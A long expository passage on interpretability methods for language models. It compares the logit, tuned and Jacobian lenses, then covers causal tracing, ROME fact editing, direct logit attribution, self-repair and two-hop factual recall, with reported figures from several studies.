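$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The vector stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix converts between coordinates. In the two-entry example, a matrix that swaps the entries would make the lens show "Rome" at layer 20.

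Belrose and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the maps. Each map started as the identity, so the lens was initially a plain logit lens. Training then reduced the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction over 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. A map trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B transferred to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little loss in performance.

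A lens can make good predictions from features that the model doesn't use, so the paper adds two causal checks. In the first, the researchers searched for the directions in the stream whose removal changed the tuned lens's prediction most. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's value along it with the average over a dataset. They then removed the same directions in the running model and measured the effect on its output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

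The second check compared the kind of change as well as its size. The researchers replaced the part of a state along the ten most important directions with the corresponding part from another text, then tested whether the lens's prediction and the model's output changed in the same way. Agreement was higher in later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer of Pythia 160M.

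### Does a trained map run ahead of the model?

One objection to the tuned lens is that its map may learn to do some of the later layers' computation, because it is trained to match the final prediction, which depends on those layers. In the two-entry example, the same swap turns (0, 1) into "Rome" whether the middle layers already represent "Rome" in different coordinates or the second entry means "Colosseum". In the first case, the map translates an answer that was already there, but in the second it adds a fact that the model had not yet retrieved.

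The paper answers this concern by noting that the lens is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct next token. A probe trained on correct answers could learn information that the model lacks, and matching the model's output removes that incentive. However, the lens could still learn to compute at layer 20 what the model doesn't compute until layer 30.

The causal checks also can't show whether the tuned lens predicted "Rome" before the model had computed it. Removing the "Colosseum" direction would change both the lens's prediction and the model's output, since the later layer needs that direction to find "Rome". The two effects would correlate strongly even if the lens had made its prediction first. The problem is limited, though, because the lens applies only one matrix and one constant, which can't reproduce everything that a stack of attention and MLP sublayers does.

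Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report what looks like running ahead in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. One prompt has the answer "red", which the model reaches by way of the planet Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments before layer 58, then "Mars" and "red". "Mars" did appear among the tuned lens's lower-ranked tokens in some layers, but the likely output displaced it from the top ranks.

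In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was nearly the identity, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector. This vector is the same for every input, so it can improve the average prediction, for example by raising the logits of common tokens, without revealing anything new about the text at hand. A better score in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model already has a prediction there.

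This is one reason some researchers still use the untrained lens. It has no parameters to fit, so it can't learn a shortcut past the later layers, and it can show content that never becomes the output. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues describe, one participant gave a Llama model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Training a lens to match the final output encourages it to leave out such intermediate predictions. Gurnee and colleagues likewise find the logit lens "quite useful in practice" and the tuned lens less so.

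The choice of lens can reverse a finding. For each example, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model had learned that example. On one task, recognising duplicate questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens

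Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens, which corrects for later layers without training a map to match the output. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the end of the network:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$.
2. Work out how a tiny change to each entry of $h_{\ell,t}$ would change each entry of the final stream, both at that position and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix.
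3. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\geq t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

4. To read a state, multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

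With $J_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again. If only one layer remains and one considers a single position, the Jacobian is the identity plus the rate of change of what that layer writes. The logit lens keeps the first part and drops the second. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the stream just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise.)

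Suppose two entries of a state are always equal in ordinary text, but later layers use only the second and double it to get a logit. A trained map fits equally well whether it doubles the first entry, doubles the second or adds the two. The Jacobian gives only the map that doubles the second, because changing the first entry alone doesn't change the logit.

| Lens | What it does to the state first | Origin of the correction | Top tokens on the Mars prompt |
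| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | nothing | none | fragments below layer 58, then "Mars", "red" |
| Tuned | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | training to match the output | "red" from layer 38 |
| Jacobian | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | average effect of small changes | "color", "Mars", "red" |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically using six sets of prompts on which the model should compute a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four, and the tuned lens came last overall. The score counted a concept as found if it ranked highly at any layer, so the results are evidence that the Jacobian lens detects such concepts, but not that it finds them at the right depth.

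Interventions give some evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped only the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps along Jacobian-lens directions changed answers to the intended alternative more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions.

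In one case, activation patching also located the steps of a calculation at the same depths as the lens. Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answers without written working. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank soon after layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer 49 only in the final layers. The agreement supports reading the lens as a timeline more strongly than the rankings alone do, though only for a single kind of problem.

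The objection to the tuned lens also partly applies to the Jacobian lens. If a later layer turns "Colosseum" into "Rome", a change along the "Colosseum" direction affects the logit for "Rome", and the Jacobian includes that effect. Averaging over many unrelated texts should dilute lookups that happen only in particular contexts. Even so, the lens shows the words that a state tends to make the model output, now or later, rather than simply what the state contains.

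### Early, middle and final layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide the model into three ranges. Up to about layer 38, the output of their lens is mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it often names concepts the model is working with. They call this range the workspace, after a neuroscience theory about information that many parts of the brain can use. In the last few layers, the lens output switches to predictions of the next token.

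Several measurements change at about the same points. At the start of the middle range, the lens's scores begin to concentrate on a few tokens, and the top token begins to stay the same across neighbouring positions. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle range and jumps at the end. But all of these measurements come from the lens itself, and the researchers acknowledge that the empty early range could be an artefact. The average Jacobian has to bridge the whole distance to the final layer and may be a poor guide to states that far away.

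They therefore ran a test that doesn't need the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They measured where the state at that position lay on the line between the states for the two pure inputs. In the early layers, a 60:40 blend gave a state roughly 60% of the way along. From about layer 38, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the blend changed.

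Something in the model changes near layer 38, but the test doesn't establish that earlier layers hold nothing that could be put into words. In the same experiment, when the input was a single, unblended country, the lens began to show that country after only a few layers.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can use information that the Jacobian lens doesn't reveal. The model read passages with lines of roughly equal length and continued them, breaking its own lines at about the right point. This requires keeping track of line length, but the lens showed essentially no numbers. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer accordingly. The same replacement didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

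The lens also sometimes showed a word that the model's output did not depend on. With passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the researchers asked the model to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

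An independent replication compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two much smaller models and got the opposite result. It used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top choice for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two lenses differed by only one rank at the remaining layer. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the model's top choice thousands of places down.

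Gurnee and colleagues, who invented the Jacobian lens, don't claim that it matches the next-token prediction, which is what this measure tests. In Sonnet 4.5, too, they found it the worst of the three lenses at this. They consider that a feature, since they want to see what the model is working with before it answers. For example, the lens scores worse on this measure if it shows "Mars" where the output is "red", even though it is working as designed.

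The replication's other measure is harder to dismiss, because it scored how much probability each lens gave to the next five tokens of the actual text, and the Jacobian lens takes effects on later tokens into account. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all five positions by 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. But a lens could identify the topic of the coming text and still do badly on this measure, because many of the next five tokens are words like "the" and "of", and a log-probability score drops sharply when a lens is confident in the wrong token.

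The average Jacobian also seems harder to estimate well in GPT-2. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, although the logit lens remained far ahead. In Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens did not meaningfully improve results. Too little data is a less likely explanation, because the replication got nearly the same result with 150 texts as with 30, and in Sonnet 4.5 the Jacobian lens beat the other two at finding hidden concepts with as few as 10 texts.

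A lens that nearly ignores the input can still get a good rank score, because common tokens are often near the top of the model's real prediction. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in its matrix made the Jacobian lens score best at 7 of the 11 layers, but over all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

The replication gives good reason not to use the Jacobian lens as a next-token predictor on small GPT-2 models. It did not test whether the lens finds unspoken concepts in those models or whether swapping them changes the model's answer, and the case for the lens rests on those two tests. Most of the original evidence comes from Anthropic's closed models, so outsiders can't repeat those experiments.

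### Different model families

A finding made with the logit lens may fail to appear in another family of models because of a problem with the lens. Earlier researchers had given models prompts with incorrect worked examples and found that predictions from intermediate layers were often more accurate than those from the final layer. They could not test this in BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where the logit lens performs badly. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and found a similar pattern in one BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, with accuracy peaking at an earlier layer and falling to chance by the last.

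In other cases the pattern itself may not generalise. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, examined DoLa, a method that uses the logit lens to make answers more factual. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually, mostly in later layers. At each step it picks the earlier layer $P$ whose lens prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores each token that the final layer considers plausible by how much its probability has grown since then:

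$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(v)}{q_P(v)}$$

A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.3 gets a higher score than one whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, although the second token is more probable at the end.

The DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using two benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, and FACTOR tests whether it prefers the factual continuation of a news text. (They also tested up to 36 models from 14 families, but with steering methods that build on activation patching rather than the lens.) The table gives accuracy without and with DoLa for six of the ten models, using the best settings found for each.

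| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 improved clearly on both benchmarks, and part of its originally reported gain came from a scoring error. On a second TruthfulQA measure, the share of probability that goes to true answers, the originally reported score rose from 0.41 to 0.64. With correctly normalised probabilities, it rose to 0.52.

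To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low for much of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer, which differs between models. Comparing the final layer with an early one does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because both probabilities rise from near zero. Since the researchers used only the logit lens, a late jump could mean that the model selects its answer late, or that it represents the answer earlier in coordinates that the unembedding can't use.

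## Locating a recalled fact by intervention and attribution

Interventions avoid this ambiguity in the logit lens because they don't require decoding the state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to argue that GPT models recall facts in the MLPs of their middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", that token is the end of "Needle". On their account, the MLPs there write properties of the Space Needle into the residual stream, including its location in Seattle, and attention in later layers then copies the relevant property to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

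### Causal tracing step by step

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its state at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, enough to make the probability of "Seattle" drop.
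3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run, but at one layer and one position they put back the state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

The effect of a state is how much the probability of the right answer rises from the second run to the third. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of these effects.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, a loss of 18.6 points by the paper's figures. At the last subject token, restoring a single state helped most at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. (An appendix implies a smaller recovery, about 6.5 points.) Restoring states near the top of the stack at the end of the prompt also had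 large effects, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there.

The state at a given layer is the sum of everything written up to that layer, so the peak at layer 15 doesn't isolate what that layer wrote. If the researchers restore the state at a very early layer, the layers above it still draw on other subject tokens that are corrupted. If they restore it at a very late layer, attention heads at later positions have already read the corrupted version. The effect should therefore peak where the state contains much of the information needed for the answer and later positions haven't yet read it.

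To find which components wrote the information, Meng and colleagues restored sublayer outputs instead of whole states. Restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive ones. The best window, layers 13 to 22 (centred on layer 17), recovered 6.6 points. Attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32. With layers numbered from 0, the MLP window runs from a relative depth of 0.27 to 0.46, so "middle layers" here means roughly the second quarter of the model.

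They also restored a state at the subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Apparently the early states depend on the MLPs above them to affect the answer, and the later states already contain what those MLPs add. This is better evidence of a lookup than the peak is, because it distinguishes states before the MLPs' output is added from states after.

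The same general pattern appeared in models with 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the peak layers differed. The pattern doesn't fit every fact. For example, when the subject was "Windows Media Player" and the answer was its maker, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the end of the name.

### Why the peak moves

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran the experiment both with noise and with the subject replaced by a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

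One reason may be that the two corruptions remove different information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so swapping one for the other keeps that shared information. Restoring a state can only show where the model handles the difference between them. Noise removes the shared information as well.

Noise can also put the model into states that never occur in ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when GPT-2 small had a different task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and on clean prompts they gave it 58% of their attention on average. After noise was added to the second "John", they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the logit difference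 after a swap of names, but only about half of it after noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise as illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

The width of the window also affects the result. Restoring one MLP at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same MLPs separately. The restored layers may jointly do something that none does alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from passing between them.

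Part of the excess can come from measuring in probabilities. Suppose two tokens compete and the correct one trails by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a layer that adds 2 logits raises this to 11.9%, a gain of 10 points. Restoring two such layers raises it to 50%, a gain of 48 points instead of 20, even though their contributions to the logits add up. But Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their settings, which included logit differences, so the use of probabilities is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

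When patching one layer doesn't change the output, it can mean that several layers contribute jointly. In GPT-2 XL, patching each MLP output by itself changed almost nothing, but patching ten together recovered about a third of the lost probability. An unchanged output can also mean that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, which is the common interpretation and the one Lincroft and colleagues give.

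The choice of measure affects which subject tokens appear to matter most. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. When they swapped the subject, the last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect in logit difference.

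### Editing facts outside the traced layers

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the vector inside the MLP at the last subject token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. The edit is

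$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

where $C$ summarises the keys found in ordinary text and the vector $\Lambda$ makes $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Among all changes that store the new pair, this one disturbs the existing pairs least, in the sense of squared error. In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took the match with causal tracing as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

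That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For some of these, tracing peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the range that editors usually target. The researchers then edited each fact at nine different layers and compared two scores at each layer:

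$$\text{tracing} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The first uses the probability of the true answer and windows of five MLPs. The second uses the probability of the new, false answer before and after the edit. For example, an edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.95 has a rewrite score of 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

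At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing scores and rewrite scores was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The two scores should rise together if facts are easiest to change where tracing locates them. Over all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

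These two percentages are less decisive than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer. There was little variation at the other layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from an artificial task built to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

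The study therefore refutes the assumption that the best layer for editing a fact is the one with the strongest trace. It also makes successful edits much weaker evidence of where facts are stored than they seemed. ROME finds $v_*$ by searching for an output that makes the remaining layers produce the new answer. If the search succeeds, an output at that layer can control the answer, but the original fact may have entered the stream elsewhere.

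The finding by Hase and colleagues doesn't refute the tracing results. They still regard tracing as informative about which representations carry a fact, and they note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. The finding is also consistent with part of the original account. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, and Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

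### Direct logit attribution

Tracing and editing both change the model's computation. Direct logit attribution instead divides up the logit from a single ordinary run. For a token $v$, that logit is

$$\mathrm{logit}(v) = \frac{1}{\sigma(h_L)}\left(h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l + m_l)\right) G\,w_v$$

Here $w_v$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $v$, and $G$ contains the learned gains of the final normalisation. The divisor $\sigma(h_L)$ is the root mean square of the entries of the final state. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the direct contribution of the attention sublayer in layer $l$ as

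$$D_l(v) = \frac{a_l\,G\,w_v}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

and do the same for MLPs with $m_l$. The divisor is the one from the full run, even though $a_l$ by itself would have a different size. Using a separate divisor for each sublayer would rescale small outputs and large ones to the same size, and the contributions would no longer add up to the logit. McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average over the vocabulary from each set of logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities.

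The sum includes only outputs at the last position. An MLP at the word "Needle" writes to a different stream, so its direct contribution to the next-word prediction is exactly zero, even if the MLP is important. Suppose that MLPs around layer 15 write "Seattle" there and that a head in layer 32 copies it to the end of the prompt. Direct logit attribution would assign the whole amount to layer 32. It would do the same if the earlier layers had supplied only the subject's identity and the head had looked up the city itself. The method identifies only the layer that wrote the answer at the last position in a form the unembedding uses.

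Even at the last position, an earlier layer's direct contribution excludes information that a later layer converts into the answer. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. Removing early layers had a large total effect on the answer's logit, but those layers made almost no direct contribution. For the very last layers, only the direct contribution was appreciable, because few later layers remain to use their output.

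### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and at most layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. This is unexpected, because ablation removes that contribution and may also deprive later layers of something they need. The researchers replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each. In their examples, when they removed an important attention layer, attention in layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer, and later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

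The second response also occurred in the invented four-layer example, where one layer had been cancelling part of another's output. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. The earlier discovery of backup heads in GPT-2 small had led researchers to suspect that compensation was caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

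Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes later components compensated so strongly that removing the head raised the correct answer's logit.

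Some of this repair needs no response from any head or MLP. Removing a head usually makes the final state smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and increases all the remaining contributions. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution at the old scale. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio of only 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. Replacing a head's output with zeros can distort the scale especially strongly, so they suggest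 avoiding that kind of ablation or freezing the normalisation.

Individual neurons do part of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

A small effect from an ablation is thus poor evidence that a layer or head did little in the original run. Ablation is still useful because later layers usually compensate for only part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they often still rank highest even when ablation substantially underestimates their effects. Ablation is more likely to mislead when a component is borderline, or when comparing layers for which later layers compensate to different degrees.

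### Corrections in ordinary runs

These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in newer models without removing anything. They compared the vectors that layers write by measuring their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens, while vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. The similarity of two random vectors of the size used in Llama 3.1 8B would rarely be more than 0.03 from zero.

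If two writes have equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. But the cancellation is selective, with some directions almost fully reversed and others reinforced. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's write, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They interpret this as layers adding candidate features that the next layer partly removes.

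The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include the range where Meng and colleagues located factual recall. It was absent from the GPT-2 family, which they used for most of their tracing. In the newer models, a layer might write a property of the subject that the next layer largely removes, so finding the property in one layer's output doesn't show that later positions read it. Ablating the earlier layer would also weaken the next layer's correction, so the ablation would have a smaller effect than the size of the earlier layer's write suggests. Patrawala and colleagues measured these corrections on general text, and the corrections may differ in size when a model recalls a particular fact.

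### What would show recall at one layer

If a model recalls a fact at layer $l$, the residual stream before that layer should identify the subject but not yet contain the answer, and the layer's own output should add the answer. Showing that the layer matters is not enough to establish this.

A narrower version of the freezing experiment could test this with causal tracing. Researchers would restore the clean state entering layer $l$ while holding only that layer's MLP at its corrupted output. The answer should stay lost until they also restore the MLP's output. If it returns sooner, another layer can do the lookup. The result would need to hold for individual facts, when subjects are swapped and when the effect is measured in logit differences. An experiment on a ten-layer window can only support a claim about those ten layers together.

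ROME can edit facts successfully at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so a successful edit at layer $l$ is not evidence that the fact is located there. It would be evidence only if edits to the same fact failed at other layers.

In direct logit attribution, a large contribution from layer $l$ would support recall at that layer only if there were also evidence that the layer didn't copy the answer from an earlier one. Intervening on the states that its heads read could provide that evidence. A small contribution would not be evidence against recall, especially if the lookup happens at the subject token, where the direct contribution is always zero.

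Ablating layer $l$ should remove the fact but leave the model able to answer other questions of the same form, since otherwise the damage may be general. If the model still answers correctly, researchers need to compare the later layers' contributions before and after the ablation, holding the final normalisation fixed, before concluding that layer $l$ had no part in recalling the fact.

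## Two-step factual questions and the order of steps

Recalling a single fact takes one lookup, whichever layer it happens in. Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" seems to take two, because Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each fact a hop and the intermediate entity, Texas, the bridge. Depth here means serial order, because if a model uses Texas to find Austin within a single pass, it must look up the capital in a later layer than the one where it identified the state. This holds even if the two lookups happen at different tokens, since attention in one layer can't read the output of later layers.

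A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took these steps, because it may have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If the model writes "Texas" before it answers, it looks up the capital in a new pass and can do so in any layer.

### Where the bridge becomes readable

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compiled 82,020 two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped every question that a model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

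They then read the model's states with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself as the decoder. They copied one token's state into a second prompt, which listed names with short descriptions and ended in a placeholder. The copied state replaced the placeholder's state at some layer, and the model then wrote a description. If the description named John Lennon, they counted him as present in the original state.

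The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly. The last column gives the results of a repair experiment on failed questions, first for "Imagine" and then for the last token.

| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token | Failed questions repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 41%, 42% |
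| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 32%, 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 39%, 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 57%, 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 66%, 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 63%, 62% |

In every model, the bridge appears at "Imagine" before the answer appears at the end of the prompt, as the two-step account predicts. At the last token, however, the answer appears earlier on average than the bridge in three of the six models. This can happen if the model identifies John Lennon at "Imagine" and doesn't need to represent him at the last token. Each average also covers only the questions where decoding succeeded, so the columns cover slightly different sets of questions.

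Patchscopes may detect the bridge entity at too early a layer, because the copied state passes through the remaining layers of the second run, and those layers could compute who performed "Imagine". The same objection applies to the tuned lens, but it is stronger here because the decoder can be most of a language model instead of a single matrix.

Biran and colleagues also blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven consecutive layers at a time and checked whether the model still answered correctly. With this test and two decoding tests, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. But a question counted if any one test was positive, and blocking attention would also stop information about the song itself, so these figures don't establish that the model used John Lennon to find Yoko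 Ono.

### Back-patching

The failed questions in the table are ones where the model could retrieve each fact separately but couldn't combine them. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model had retrieved the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer stored the fact needed next. To test this, they saved a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer. They call this back-patching. In a model with 32 layers, moving a state from layer 20 to layer 10 means a computation can pass through 42 layers, because it can go through the ten layers in between twice.

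Back-patching repaired 32% to 66% of the failed questions. A question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations. The rates therefore measure how often at least one combination works, not how often a fixed choice of layers would. A useful baseline would be the share of questions repaired by chance when the same number of patches use unrelated states.

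Patchscopes also found the right answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of the failed questions, so some repairs may have strengthened an answer the model had already found, without helping it take the second step. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge became readable later on failed questions than on correct ones (layer 11.9 compared with 8.9), but in two of the six models it became readable slightly earlier. Back-patching therefore supports the claim that another run through some of the layers can help, but it is only weak evidence that the failures happen because the bridge appears too late.

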